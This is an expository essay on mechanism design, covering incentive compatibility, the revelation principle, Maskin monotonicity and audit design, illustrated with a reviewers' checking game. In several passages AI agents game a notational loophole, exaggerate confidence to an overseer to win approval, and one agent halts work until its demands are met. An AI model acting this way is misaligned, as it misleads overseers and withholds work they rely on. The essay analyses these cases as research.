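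Some designers try to make the two rankings agree from the start. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) calls a mechanism focal if truth-telling maximizes the sum of the agents' expected payments, and strongly focal if it maximizes every agent's expected payment. (Schelling uses "focal" in a different sense.) If checking counts as truth-telling, the original checking game is strongly focal, because no reviewer can get more than 4. Raising the payoff for joint skimming to 5 makes it neither focal nor strongly focal. But even a strongly focal mechanism can end up in a bad equilibrium, since reviewers who doubt each other may skim in the original game too. The definition also doesn't consider how the outcome affects users.

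### The gain from misreporting

Most established measures concern the incentive to be dishonest rather than the amount of dishonesty. The simplest is the gain from misreporting, also called incentive-compatibility regret. Let Uᵢ(m | θᵢ) be player i's expected payoff from sending message m when its private information is θᵢ and the others are honest. Then

regretᵢ = max over θᵢ and m of [Uᵢ(m | θᵢ) − Uᵢ(honest message | θᵢ)].

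A mechanism is ε-incentive compatible if no player's regret exceeds ε. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (Dube, 2026) uses this standard definition. For example, in a first-price auction with one rival who is equally likely to bid anything from 0 to 300, a bidder who values the item at 200 gains nothing by bidding honestly. The best bid is 100, which wins a third of the time and gains 100 when it wins. At this value, misreporting therefore gains the bidder 33.3 on average.

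Zero regret shows only that honesty is an equilibrium. In the original checking game, a reviewer who abandons joint checking loses 1, so nobody gains by departing from the rules. But joint skimming is still an equilibrium. The same limit applies to a theorem in *A Tunable Incentive Mechanism for Binary Aggregation Without Verification* (2026), under which everyone conforming is an equilibrium if a lone agent cannot profit by not conforming. The paper notes that there may be other equilibria.

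### How much a liar needs to know

A false report can be risky for a player who does not know what the others will report. Hartman, Segal-Halevi and Tao (2025), in *It's Not All Black and White*, use this risk to define a degree of truthfulness. Given what a player knows, a false report is safe if it never does worse than the truth, and profitable if it sometimes does better. The degree is the smallest number of other players' reports that could, if known, give some player a safe and profitable false report. If no such number exists, the degree is n, the number of players, and honesty is always a best choice.

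| Auction | What the winner pays | Degree of truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| First-price | Its own bid | 0 |
| First-price with a discount | A fixed percentage less than its own bid | 1 |
| Average-price | A weighted average of its own bid and the second-highest | n − 1 |
| Second-price | The second-highest bid | n |

In a first-price auction, an honest bidder gains nothing even by winning, so bidding slightly less cannot hurt. If the winner gets a discount, an honest bidder profits from winning, and a lower bid might lose that profit. But a bidder who knows a little about rival bids can bid dishonestly without that risk. Suppose the discount is 10%, and a bidder who values the item at 90 knows that a rival will bid 95. An honest bid would lose. A bid of 97 is safe because it either loses too or wins at a price of 87.3, which is below the bidder's value.

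A high degree does not guarantee nearly honest bids. Suppose ten bidders have independent values, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. In the symmetric equilibrium of a first-price auction, each bids 90% of its value. If the winner instead pays 90% of its own bid plus 10% of the second-highest bid, each bids about 91% of its value. The degree rises from 0 to 9, but the bids barely change because bidders who maximize their average payoff will accept some risk.

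### Honesty towards an AI agent

When an AI agent acts for someone, that person may gain by misdescribing their wishes to their own agent. Dube calls the agent a proxy and writes πᵢ(θᵢ) for the action it takes after an honest report. Reachᵢ is the set of actions that the person could get from the proxy by some report, honest or not. The proxy's within-range regret is

Wᵢ(θᵢ) = max over m in Reachᵢ of Uᵢ(m | θᵢ) − Uᵢ(πᵢ(θᵢ) | θᵢ).

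This is exactly the most the person can gain by misreporting, because choosing a report amounts to choosing a reachable action.

Dube tested 25 language models as proxies in the first-price auction described above, with a cap on their bids. The cap left bids up to 40 unchanged and removed 60% of any amount above 40. For a client who valued the item at 200, the cap reduced the ideal bid of 100 to 64, which lowered the client's average gain from 33.3 to 29.0. By claiming a value of 380, the client could get a bid of 190, which the cap would reduce to the ideal 100.

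The client could benefit from misreporting with every model. With the 17 models that bid optimally throughout, the client could gain an average of 5.79 across five values by reporting 1.76 times the true value. The cap was Dube's own, so the experiment shows how such a rule can reward exaggeration but does not measure how often real safety rules do so.

Dube also proved that if a guardrail stops an honest report from leading to the best action but leaves that action reachable, honesty is no longer the best policy, because some other report must lead to it. A filter applied after the model has chosen its output can therefore encourage people to reword their requests. A model that chooses the best output from those permitted gives them no reason to do so, though some outputs become unavailable.

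Low within-range regret does not make a mechanism good. A proxy that ignores its instructions has a within-range regret of zero, because no report changes what it does. In one of Dube's examples, two proxies play a game with the same payoffs as the checking game, and a guardrail turns every attempt to cooperate into the safe action. Nobody can then gain by misreporting, but the guardrail has removed the equilibrium worth 8 and left only the one worth 6. If the proxies were reviewers, the integrity gap would be 1.

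### The cost of gaming

In federated learning, several organizations train a shared model without pooling their data. A participant can earn more by manipulating its contribution to score well than by improving the model. Kim, Jeong and Oh (2025), in *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning*, measure the temptation and the damage separately:

Manipulability Index = max over manipulations of [net reward from manipulating − net reward from honesty],

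Price of Gaming = 1 − (welfare in the gaming equilibrium ÷ welfare under honest play).

The index counts only manipulations that do not raise welfare, which here means the shared model's true performance. (Kim and colleagues describe it in words as the gain available "without worsening welfare", but their formula has the condition the other way round.)

In the simplest version of their model, a manipulation of size z raises a participant's net reward by rz − Kz²/2 and lowers welfare by hz. The participant chooses z = r/K, so the Manipulability Index is r²/(2K) and the Price of Gaming is hr/K divided by welfare under honest play. Stricter audits increase K and reduce both measures. If the index is zero, so is the Price of Gaming.

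This link does not hold in the checking game. A lone reviewer cannot gain by abandoning joint checking, so the Manipulability Index is zero. But if welfare is the reviewers' total payoff, the Price of Gaming when both skim is 1 − 6/8 = 1/4. Kim and colleagues' result concerns small departures from an honest starting point, whereas reviewers may skim simply because they expect each other to.

The Price of Gaming also depends on whose welfare counts. When joint skimming gives each player 5, the Price of Gaming is 1 − 10/8 = −1/4, so gaming appears beneficial. Including the users' loss of 6 reduces the total from 10 to 4 and raises the Price of Gaming to 1 − 4/8 = 1/2.

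A participant may also be able to influence its own evaluation, for example if a language model reads an adviser's report and then judges whether the advice was good. Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, derives a condition under which honest advice still pays:

γ > D + 2Lε.

Here γ is the adviser's gain from honesty under an evaluation it cannot influence, and D is its personal stake in the decision. L measures how strongly its payment responds to the evaluation, and ε measures how far its own report can shift that evaluation.

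For example, if γ = 1, D = 0.4, L = 3 and ε = 0.2, the condition fails because 0.4 + 1.2 is more than 1. Paying ten times as much does not help, since it multiplies both γ and L by ten, and 0.4 + 12 is still more than 10. But if the adviser cannot influence the evaluation of a random half of its reports, the effective ε falls to 0.1 and the two sides are equal, so any larger share satisfies the condition. Della Penna calls integrity a "threshold good". In this example, the designer needs to audit just over half the reports, and further audits do not strengthen the guarantee.

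### Full welfare from untruthful reports

Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, study a case in which insisting on honest reports would reduce welfare. An AI agent knows the probability p that an action it wants to take will succeed, and reports a probability r to an overseer. A fixed scoring rule rewards accuracy, but the agent also values permission to act. Under the Brier score, which penalizes squared errors, the agent maximizes

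−β(r − p)² + γq(r),

where q(r) is the chance of approval after report r, β is the weight on accuracy and γ is the value of approval. The overseer can choose only the approval rule q.

Suppose the overseer gains 6 if an approved action succeeds, loses 4 if it fails, and gets 0 if it withholds approval, so it wants to approve whenever the probability of success, p, is above 0.4. In Lovén and Tarkoma's example, γ/β is 0.09, so an agent will exaggerate by up to √0.09 = 0.3 to get approval. If the overseer requires a report of at least 0.4, agents whose true probability is only 0.1 can get approved. If it requires 0.7, it approves exactly the agents whose true probability is at least 0.4. Agents between 0.4 and 0.7 all report 0.7, and everyone else reports honestly.

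The table assumes that p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

| Approval rule | Agents who misreport | Overseer's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone | None | 1.00 |
| Approve reports of at least 0.4 | 30% | 1.35 |
| Approve reports of at least 0.7 | 30% | 1.80 |

The overseer could not do better than 1.80 even if it knew every agent's p. The second and third rules have the same integrity gap, measured by either the share of agents who misreport or the average exaggeration, which is 0.045 under both rules. The third rule does better than the second because it takes the exaggeration into account.

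Under this scoring rule, agents are honest only if approval does not depend on their reports. If a higher report improved the chance of approval, some agents would gain by exaggerating, because the penalty for a small error is tiny. An overseer who insists on honest reports therefore has to treat every agent alike and can get at most 1.00.

This is consistent with the revelation principle, because a designer who could also charge agents exactly γ for approval could get honest reports and the same 1.80. The charge would cancel the benefit of exaggerating. But an agent whose rewards come from earlier training may have nothing to pay with.

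The example also shows that the gain from misreporting is a poor guide to how much an agent misreports. When β = 1, an agent with p = 0.41 exaggerates by 0.29 and gains only 0.0059, while one with p = 0.69 exaggerates by 0.01 and gains 0.0899.

The result requires γ/β to be at most 0.36, which is the accuracy penalty for an agent with p = 0.4 that claims to be certain of success. If approval is worth more than that, no rule that only approves or refuses can sort the agents correctly. The overseer also needs to know γ/β. If the true value were 0.16, agents with p as low as 0.3 would pass the 0.7 requirement.

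Honest confidence reporting can also break down when the person receiving the reports has not committed to a rule for responding to them. *The Confidence Game* (2026) models a user who decides over two periods whether to delegate to an AI agent, and proves that truthful reporting by a strategic agent is not an equilibrium in either period. If reports were truthful in the last period, the user would delegate after a high report and refuse after a low one. An agent with low confidence would then report high confidence to earn the fee.

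### Honesty as an end and as a means

If honesty matters only as a means to welfare, Lovén and Tarkoma's overseer should accept the exaggerated reports, because honest reports would not improve any decision. It is also debatable whether the exaggerated reports are dishonest. The overseer knows that a report of exactly 0.7 means a probability between 0.4 and 0.7. If the instructions defined a report of 0.7 that way, the agents would behave the same and the integrity gap would be zero. An integrity gap is therefore a reason for concern only if the conduct the rules require is worth having.

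This defence is weaker when other people rely on the reports. Lovén and Tarkoma give the example of a clinician who reads a triage score. If the score is 0.7, the clinician cannot tell whether the agent believed 0.41 or 0.69, and may not know there is any exaggeration to correct. Lovén and Tarkoma's welfare measure also omits the burden that misreporting places on the agents. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2026) find that rules designed for allocative efficiency typically lead people to falsify their characteristics, which burdens them heavily. They identify a condition under which a rule that prevents falsification is best once the planner also counts the agents' welfare and the harm that falsification does to others.

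These are still arguments about welfare. Someone who values honesty for its own sake would object to joint skimming even if no user ever suffered, because the reviewers claim to have checked work that they skimmed. One way to include this value is to rank equilibria by

welfare − λ × integrity gap,

where λ is the weight on honesty. When joint skimming pays 5 each and users lose nothing, joint checking scores 8 and joint skimming scores 10 − λ, so checking ranks first if λ is above 2. A stricter view would reject any equilibrium whose gap exceeds a fixed limit, however high its welfare.

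A designer who cares only about welfare may have practical reasons to adopt the same limit. In that game, the best equilibrium changes when the users' loss exceeds 2, and the designer may have no reliable estimate of the loss. Finding out whether the reviewers checked is often easier than predicting every harm that would follow if they did not.

In a laboratory experiment by Han and Leal (2024), subjects usually told the truth about which principal had deviated, even though they could have gained by coordinating on a false report. But they became better at coordinating on both true and false reports as the game went on, so the result is only weak evidence that they valued honesty for itself.

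Agents that are honest only because honesty is rewarded may start cheating once cheating is rewarded more. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes Google DeepMind mathematics agents that worked alongside others exploiting a loophole in the notation. Some honest agents began to cheat after their genuine proofs repeatedly lost to the exploit. Another, called prover-beta, instead filed bug reports asking for disqualifications and wrote that it would stop proving until integrity was restored.

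Agents that stay honest even when it hurts them can be valuable even to a designer who cares only about welfare. *Incentive-Compatible Recovery from Manipulated Signals, with Applications to Decentralized Physical Infrastructure* (2025) studies a mechanism that checks observers' reports against each other. If there is any chance that one observer is unconditionally honest, the truthful equilibrium is the only equilibrium, because every coordinated lie risks exposure.

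The checking game lacks this property. A 1% chance that a reviewer's partner always checks would not give the reviewer a reason to stop skimming, since checking is better than skimming only if the partner checks more than 75% of the time. A small chance of unconditional honesty matters only if the rules reward an agent for being honest when most others are not.

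## Designing rules so that every equilibrium is acceptable

A designer can add such a reward to the checking game. Suppose each reviewer has a third option of documenting its check with enough evidence for the designer to verify the work. A reviewer who does this receives 3.5 whatever its partner does, and a documented check affects the partner's reward in the same way as an ordinary check. The table gives reviewer A's payoffs, and B's are symmetric.

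| | B checks | B documents | B skims |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A checks** | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| **A documents** | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| **A skims** | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Documenting a check always yields more than skimming, so neither reviewer skims. When the partner doesn't skim, an ordinary check yields 4 and a documented one 3.5, so both reviewers choose the ordinary check. This is now the only equilibrium. The new option removes a bad equilibrium, whereas the new road in Braess's network ruined a good one. If the reviewers reason this way, neither documents a check, so the designer never pays for the option.

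### Partial and full implementation

The original checking game partially implements joint checking, which means at least one equilibrium leads to it. The game with the third option fully implements it, because every equilibrium leads to joint checking. *Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality* (Maskin, 1998) defines full implementation to mean that, whatever the participants' preferences are, every outcome the designer considers optimal can arise in some Nash equilibrium, and every Nash equilibrium gives an optimal outcome. If only one outcome is optimal in each situation, the mechanism must have an equilibrium, and all its equilibria must lead to that outcome.

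Full implementation is a condition on outcomes, not on honesty. *Reasoning about Social Choice Functions* (2011) shows that neither implies the other, even with two voters and two options, a and b. Suppose the designer wants b only if both voters prefer it, and so selects b only if both vote for it. Honest voting is an equilibrium. But if both prefer b and both vote for a, that is also an equilibrium, because neither can change the result alone, and it gives the wrong outcome. Now suppose the first voter decides alone, but the ballot labels are swapped, so that a vote for a selects b and a vote for b selects a. Every equilibrium then gives the first voter's favourite, but the voter must vote falsely to get it.

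### The revelation principle

By the revelation principle, a designer can reproduce any equilibrium of any mechanism as an equilibrium of a direct mechanism, in which participants only report their private information and do so honestly. Maskin and Sjostrom (2002), in *Implementation Theory*, credit Allan Gibbard with first stating the principle in 1973.

The proof is short. Suppose that in the original equilibrium, participant i sends the message σᵢ(θᵢ) when its private information is θᵢ, and that the rule g turns messages into outcomes. The designer replaces g with

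D(θ₁, …, θₙ) = g(σ₁(θ₁), …, σₙ(θₙ)).

In effect, the designer promises to play each participant's equilibrium strategy on its behalf.

1. If everyone is honest, the outcome is the same as before.
2. If participant i reports θᵢ′ instead while the others are honest, it gets what the message σᵢ(θᵢ′) would have brought it in the original mechanism.
3. Participant i could have sent that message before and would not have gained from it, because σ was an equilibrium. So it does not gain from the lie either.

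This argument shows that one equilibrium of the old mechanism carries over to the new one, but it doesn't cover any others. Maskin and Sjostrom give a simple example of the problem. Three agents know everything about each other, and a planner asks each to report all of it. If two or more reports agree, the planner ignores any that differs. No agent can then change the outcome alone when all three give the same report, so it is an equilibrium for all three to tell the truth, and also for all three to tell the same lie.

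The new mechanism can even have bad equilibria that the old one lacked. *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle* (Whitmeyer, 2026) constructs a game in which two agents each have one of two types and report their type. Each gets 0 if both are honest or both lie, and −1 if only one lies, so joint lying is an equilibrium. Whitmeyer then gives each agent a third message, with a higher payoff than lying whatever the other agent does, but a lower payoff than honesty when nobody lies. Like the documented check, this message leaves honesty as the only equilibrium. A direct mechanism cannot include such a message, because an agent with two types has only two possible reports and honest agents already use both.

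Whitmeyer generalizes this into a converse of the revelation principle. Suppose a designer gives each mechanism a score between those of its worst and best equilibria, and this score varies continuously with the set of equilibrium payoffs. Then truthful direct mechanisms are good enough in every environment only if the score is that of the best equilibrium. Whitmeyer therefore calls the revelation principle a "principle of optimism". A designer who is worried about worse equilibria may have to consider more complicated rules.

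### A bad equilibrium of the second-price auction

A mechanism can have a bad equilibrium even when honesty is a dominant strategy. In a second-price auction, suppose one bidder values the item at 10 but bids 0, and the other values it at 1 but bids 20. The low-value bidder wins, pays 0 and gains 1, which is the most it could gain with any bid. The high-value bidder could win only by bidding at least 20, and would then pay 20 for something worth 10 to it. Neither can gain by changing its bid, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Measured by the item's value to the winner, welfare is 1 instead of 10.

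The same thing happens whenever the low-value bidder bids at least 10 and the other bids at most 1. Since the low value could be arbitrarily small, the price of anarchy has no upper limit.

The usual reply is that both bids are weakly dominated, meaning that some other bid never does worse and sometimes does better. If the high-value bidder had bid 10, the low-value bidder would have won with the bid of 20 and lost 9, while an honest bid of 1 would have lost nothing. If the low-value bidder had bid 5, the high-value bidder would have missed a gain of 5 by bidding 0.

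This reply is enough if bidders allow for any rival bid, however unlikely. Suppose the low-value bidder thinks its rival will bid 0 with probability 99% and 10 with probability 1%. It then expects

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 9 = 0.90

from bidding 20, and 0.99 from bidding honestly. Even a small doubt is therefore enough to make honesty strictly better.

The reply is weaker for agents that learn only from experience. As long as the rival keeps bidding 0, bids of 20 and 1 earn the same, so the learner never finds out that bidding 20 is risky. Maskin and Sjostrom cite work by Antonio Cabrales and Giovanni Ponti in which evolutionary dynamics lead to the wrong equilibrium in mechanisms that rely on players avoiding weakly dominated strategies. In repeated auctions, a bidder may also profit from a reputation for bidding 20, because rivals who expect to lose have no reason to compete.

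Other mechanisms with dominant strategies have the same weakness. Suppose three agents vote on a budget and the middle vote wins. Honesty is a dominant strategy for an agent that wants the result as close as possible to its ideal. But if all three want a budget of 8 and vote for 2, no agent can change the result alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* calls a rule securely implementable if one mechanism gives the right outcome both in dominant strategies and in every Nash equilibrium, and notes that this is a much stronger requirement.

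### Maskin monotonicity

Maskin worked out which goals a designer can fully implement in Nash equilibrium. In his setting, the participants know each other's preferences but the designer does not. A state is a complete description of those preferences, and a social choice rule lists the acceptable outcomes in each state.

A rule is monotonic if any outcome a that is acceptable in one state is also acceptable in every other state where a has not fallen in anyone's ranking. This means that if an agent liked a at least as much as some alternative in the first state, it still does in the second.

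The judgement of Solomon fails this condition. Two women, Anna and Beth, claim the same child, and both know which of them is the mother. The mother would rather let her rival take the child than have it cut in half, while the impostor would rather have it cut in half than let the mother take it.

| | If Anna is the mother | If Beth is the mother |
|---|---|---|
| Anna's ranking, best first | Anna gets the child, Beth gets the child, cut | Anna gets the child, cut, Beth gets the child |
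| Beth's ranking, best first | Beth gets the child, cut, Anna gets the child | Beth gets the child, Anna gets the child, cut |
| Solomon's goal | Anna gets the child | Beth gets the child |

Giving the child to Anna is Anna's first choice in both columns, and it rises from last to second in Beth's ranking. It has not fallen in anyone's ranking, so a monotonic rule would still give the child to Anna when Beth is the mother.

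This example shows why monotonicity is necessary. Suppose a mechanism has an equilibrium that gives Anna the child when Anna is the mother. Then no outcome that either woman could reach by changing only her own strategy is better for her than Anna getting the child. None of those outcomes becomes more attractive by comparison when Beth is the mother, so the same strategies are still an equilibrium and Anna still gets the child. No mechanism can therefore fully implement Solomon's goal in Nash equilibrium. *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) gives the same argument for any rule. In the Bible, the impostor gives herself away by accepting the cut, but a more strategic impostor would have protested just as the mother did.

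*Correlated equilibrium implementation* (Banerjee, Chen and Sun, 2025) uses an equivalent definition that is more helpful to a designer. If the right outcome differs between a false state and the true one, some agent must be able to act as a whistle-blower. This agent must prefer some test outcome to the false state's outcome in the true state, but not in the false state. An agent who asks for the test outcome gives the designer credible evidence that the others are lying. Solomon has no such test, because any outcome that Beth prefers to Anna getting the child when Beth is the mother is one she would also prefer if Anna were the mother.

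Choosing the option with the highest total welfare can violate monotonicity. Maskin and Sjostrom note that designers can implement only rules that depend on how agents rank outcomes, even with stronger equilibrium concepts. In the earlier choice between X and Y, multiplying one agent's payoffs by 10 changed which option had the higher total but not how anyone would behave, so no mechanism can choose X in one case and Y in the other. Money can solve this problem when agents value it equally, because what they are willing to pay shows how much they care about the outcome.

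### Maskin's theorem

Monotonicity is not quite sufficient, so Maskin added a condition called no veto power, which requires an outcome to be acceptable if all agents but one rank it first. This condition often holds trivially when at least three agents divide resources, since each wants as much as possible for itself and no two have the same favourite. Maskin proved that with three or more agents, a designer can fully implement any rule that meets both conditions.

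His proof uses a single mechanism for all such rules. Each agent announces a state, an outcome and a whole number. The standard version has three parts:

1. If all agents announce the same state and the same outcome, and the outcome is acceptable in that state, they get it.
2. If all agents but one do so, the dissenter gets the outcome it announced, provided that it would like this outcome no better than the others' in the state they announced. Otherwise the others' outcome stands.
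3. In all other cases, the agent with the highest number gets the outcome it announced. *Traditional sufficient conditions for Nash implementation may fail on Internet* (2012) describes a common way to settle ties, which is to favour the agent listed first.

If everyone announces the true state and an acceptable outcome, no single agent can get an outcome it prefers by announcing something else. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium.

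Suppose everyone announces the same false state and an outcome that is unacceptable in the true state. By monotonicity, some agent can act as a whistle-blower by announcing its test outcome. It gets that outcome under part 2 and is better off, so the false announcement was not an equilibrium.

That leaves profiles in which the agents disagree. If there is a single dissenter, any of the other agents can change its announcement to trigger part 3, then win by naming a high enough number. In equilibrium, none of them can gain by doing this, so they must all already have their favourite outcome. By no veto power, that outcome is acceptable. When part 3 already applies, the same reasoning applies to every agent.

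The mechanism needs a third agent because when two agents disagree, the designer cannot tell which of them is the dissenter. Leonid Hurwicz and David Schmeidler proved in 1978 that if two agents may rank the options in any strict order, any rule that a designer can fully implement in Nash equilibrium either is dictatorial or sometimes picks an outcome that both agents would agree to abandon (Savva, Lombardi and Jain, 2026, *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism*). With three agents, a designer has better options, such as letting one agent choose which of the others will decide.

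Some difficulties remain in larger groups. According to Maskin and Sjostrom, if agents may have any strict ranking and the rule must name a single winner from three or more possible winners, only dictatorships are monotonic. To avoid dictatorship, a designer therefore has to accept more than one outcome in some states or rule out some preferences in advance. The compromise rule in *Compromise by "multimatum"* (2026) is reasonable but not monotonic, so no mechanism implements it in Nash equilibrium.

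Savva and colleagues study altruistic agents using Berge equilibrium, in which each player's opponents choose what is best for that player. Such agents cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but a designer can fully implement fewer rules with them than with selfish agents, and the two-agent impossibility extends to groups of any size. By contrast, Savva and colleagues describe research in which agents have a slight preference for honesty and lie only when the truth would leave them worse off. These agents tend to increase the number of rules a designer can implement.

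### What is wrong with naming the highest number

Part 3 of Maskin's mechanism is an integer game, which removes unwanted equilibria because a losing player can always name a higher number, as in the earlier two-player game without an equilibrium. *Price & Choose* (2022) cites Matthew Jackson's 1992 review of the problems with this method, and Banerjee and colleagues call such games "tail-chasing devices". The theory predicts that agents will not settle on a bad outcome, since they would keep outbidding each other, but it does not predict what they would do instead.

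Real message systems also limit how large a number an agent can send, and this limit can bring back bad equilibria. Suppose the highest permitted number is 100, and four agents make four different announcements, each with the number 100. The agent listed first wins the tie and gets its favourite outcome. No other agent can win by changing only its own announcement, so this is an equilibrium, however bad the outcome is for the others.

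A finite alternative, the modulo game, adds up the agents' numbers and uses the remainder after division to pick a winner. When agents disagree, one of them can always gain by changing its number, so no pure equilibrium exists. But if every agent picks its number at random, no agent can change its chance of winning by picking differently, so a mixed equilibrium remains.

Jackson proposed considering only bounded mechanisms, in which any weakly dominated strategy is dominated by one that is not itself dominated. This excludes endless chains of strategies in which each is dominated by the next. Maskin and Sjostrom defend the general constructions as a way to establish which rules a designer can implement at all. They say that anyone with a particular problem should look for a much simpler mechanism.

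*Price & Choose* presents a simpler mechanism, in which agents set prices for the outcomes and the last agent chooses. Suppose that, in money, outcome X is worth 3 to the first agent and 1 to the second, while outcome Y is worth 1 to the first and 2 to the second. The first agent sets two prices that add up to zero, and the second chooses an outcome and pays its price to the first. The first agent's best plan is to set a price of −0.5 for X and 0.5 for Y. The second agent then gets 1.5 either way, and in equilibrium it chooses X, which has the higher total value. This result relies on a stronger concept than Nash equilibrium, called subgame perfection, which assumes the second agent will choose what is best for it whatever prices it faces.

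### Weaker goals and stronger assumptions

Other approaches change what counts as a prediction of play or as success. One ignores equilibria in weakly dominated strategies, as in the reply about the second-price auction. Thomas Palfrey and Sanjay Srivastava showed in 1991 that this lets a designer implement many more rules. Maskin and Sjostrom explain why monotonicity is no longer necessary. If an outcome rises in an agent's ranking, the strategy that leads to it is still a best response, but it may become weakly dominated, in which case the equilibrium no longer counts.

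Makihara (2026), in *Robust Mechanism Design on Networks with Externalities*, shows how much it helps to assume that agents avoid weakly dominated strategies. A principal wants to give a good to whoever values it most. Agents know their own values and those of their neighbours in a network, and everyone benefits somewhat if the good goes to an agent with a higher value. If the outcome must be right whatever agents believe about each other, the principal needs two agents who are each connected to everyone else. The principal can then compare their reports and destroy part of the good if they disagree. If agents avoid weakly dominated strategies, one agent connected to everyone else is enough. Makihara acknowledges that repeatedly eliminating these strategies lacks a firm foundation in rational belief.

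Virtual implementation relaxes the goal instead, requiring the right outcome only with probability close to 1. With a small probability ε, one agent's report alone decides between a few other outcomes, so a false report would leave that agent worse off. The designer can then use these reports to check the ones that determine the main outcome. Research by Dilip Abreu, Arunava Sen and Hitoshi Matsushima around 1990 found that this works for a very large set of rules. But the designer must carry out the other outcomes when they come up. Solomon's two states differ only in how each woman ranks the cut against the other woman getting the child, so to learn the truth this way he would sometimes have to cut the child in half. An ε of 1% may be intolerable when one of the other outcomes is the release of a dangerous system, though it may be harmless when the alternative is a delayed payment.

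A third approach assumes only that people play rationalizable strategies, which need not form an equilibrium. To find these strategies, we delete every strategy that is not a best response to any belief about what others will do, then repeat this with what remains until nothing more can be deleted. A designer implements a rule in rationalizable strategies if every combination of the surviving strategies gives an acceptable outcome. The documented check achieves this in two rounds, since the first removes skimming and the second removes documenting. It works without reviewers having correct expectations about each other, as long as each is confident that their partner will not choose a strategy that is worse in every case.

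Banerjee and colleagues designed a mechanism for agents that learn from experience. It is finite, has no integer or modulo game, and fully implements any monotonic rule in correlated equilibrium if the designer can use payments. Each agent reports the whole state twice. The second report is its claim about which outcome is right, and the first determines whether it challenges the other agents' claims by asking for a test outcome. When one agent challenges another's claim, the challenged agent pays a fine larger than anything it could gain by changing the outcome. Further fines deal with lies that only the liar could expose. In equilibrium, no agent challenges another or pays a fine.

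Regret matching, a simple learning rule, leads average play towards the set of correlated equilibria. In a simulation by Banerjee and colleagues, a buyer and a seller who used it reached the desired outcome without knowing each other's preferences. However, many no-regret algorithms guarantee only a coarse correlated equilibrium, which this theorem does not cover. The proof also assumes that the agents know the state and care about the fines.

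Whitmeyer shows that payments can also make honesty the only equilibrium of a direct mechanism. The result applies when agents care only about the outcome, their own type and money, and their types are independent. Suppose two agents each have type 0 or 1 with equal probability. The designer adds a rule to the original mechanism: the first agent pays the second a large amount K if their reports match, and receives K from the second if they differ. When the second agent is honest, it reports 0 and 1 equally often, so these payments average zero for the first agent whatever it reports. If the second agent reported 1 more often, the first would gain by reporting 0, and the second would then want to report 0 too. The first would then switch to 1, so in equilibrium both must report 0 and 1 equally often. Each agent therefore faces the same mix of reports as it would from an honest partner, so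 honesty is its best response.

But the designer must know the probabilities accurately. If type 1 actually occurs 60% of the time, an agent with an honest partner gains 0.2K on average by always reporting 0. The large K that removes the bad equilibria would then also remove the honest one. Peer prediction also bases payments on how agents' reports compare.

### Designing against the worst equilibrium

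A designer who cannot eliminate every bad equilibrium can still choose the rules whose worst equilibrium is least bad. Das and colleagues do this for audits. A principal pays pay(k) to each agent that reports type k, and audits some of the reports. An audit always detects a false report, and the principal then charges the agent a penalty pen(k) that is at least as large as the payment. The principal announces the probability pₖ of auditing a report of type k, and the agents then choose the equilibrium that is worst for the principal.

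A false claim to be type k earns an agent

pay(k) − pₖ · pen(k)

on average, whatever its true type. Let u be the most that any false claim can earn. Agents whose honest payment is above u tell the truth, and those whose honest payment is below u claim one of the types that offers u. Lying therefore always comes from the lower types, up to some threshold. At the threshold, where the honest payment equals u exactly, agents are indifferent.

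Das and colleagues give an example with two equally common types. The low type's payment is 1 and the high type's is 2, with penalties of 3 and 4. An honest low type is worth 3 to the principal, and an honest high type is worth 4. A low type that claims to be high is worth nothing, and each audit costs 1. The principal needs to audit only claims to be high. If it audits a share p of them, a low type gets 2 − 4p by lying and 1 by being honest, so it lies when p is below 1/4.

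| Share of high claims audited | What low types do | Principal's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | Lie | 0.24 |
| 0.25 | Either | 0.25 to 1.875 |
| 0.26 | Tell the truth | 1.87 |

A principal that expects the best equilibrium would audit exactly 25% of high claims. If the low types then lied, its payoff would be 0.25 instead of 1.875. Auditing 26% removes this risk and lowers the payoff by only 0.005. A cautious principal has no optimal policy, because it can always improve on a rate above 25% by lowering it slightly, but it can get as close to 1.875 as it likes.

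With more types, the principal has to choose the lowest type that will be honest and the type that liars will claim to be. For each pair of choices, the principal's payoff changes linearly as u moves between two neighbouring payments, so it only needs to consider values of u just inside the two ends. This leaves m² + m candidate policies for m types, or 12 for three types. The algorithm calculates the worst equilibrium of each and picks the policy whose worst equilibrium is best, in time proportional to m².

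The best policy may still permit lying. In simulations by Das and colleagues, when most agents are of the highest type, letting everyone claim that type is better than paying for enough audits to prevent false claims. A principal that maximizes total welfare tolerates more lying than one that maximizes its own payoff, because it counts the lost payments as someone else's gain. A policy can therefore protect against the worst equilibrium and still leave a large integrity gap. Larger penalties reduce the need for audits. If the penalty for falsely claiming the high type were 8 instead of 4, auditing just over 12.5% of high claims would be enough to deter lying.

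Das and colleagues also prove that, under a fairly common condition, the best payoff the principal can guarantee is arbitrarily close to what it could get by choosing the equilibrium itself. The condition is that penalties rise proportionally no faster than payments, as when a cheat repays the money plus a fixed fine. The result depends partly on the model. When audit rates are fixed in advance, an agent's payoff does not depend on what other agents report, so there are several equilibria only when some agents are exactly indifferent. A tiny change in the rules breaks such ties, but it would not remove joint skimming from the checking game.

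A limited audit budget creates a more serious problem, because each agent who lies makes it less likely that other liars will be caught. Das and colleagues show that if the budget is too small, everyone claiming the highest type is an equilibrium under any policy. In the two-type example, suppose the principal can audit 20% of all agents. If everyone is honest, half of them claim to be high, so the principal can audit 40% of those claims, and a low type does better by being honest. If everyone claims to be high, the principal can audit only 20% of the claims, and a low type gets 2 − 0.8 = 1.2 by lying and 1 by being honest.

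To remove the bad equilibrium, the principal must be able to audit more than 25% of all agents. Once all agents are honest, auditing slightly more than a quarter of high claims, or about 12.5% of all agents, is enough to keep them honest. The remaining capacity is a reserve in case too many agents claim to be high, and the extra cost is for keeping that reserve available.

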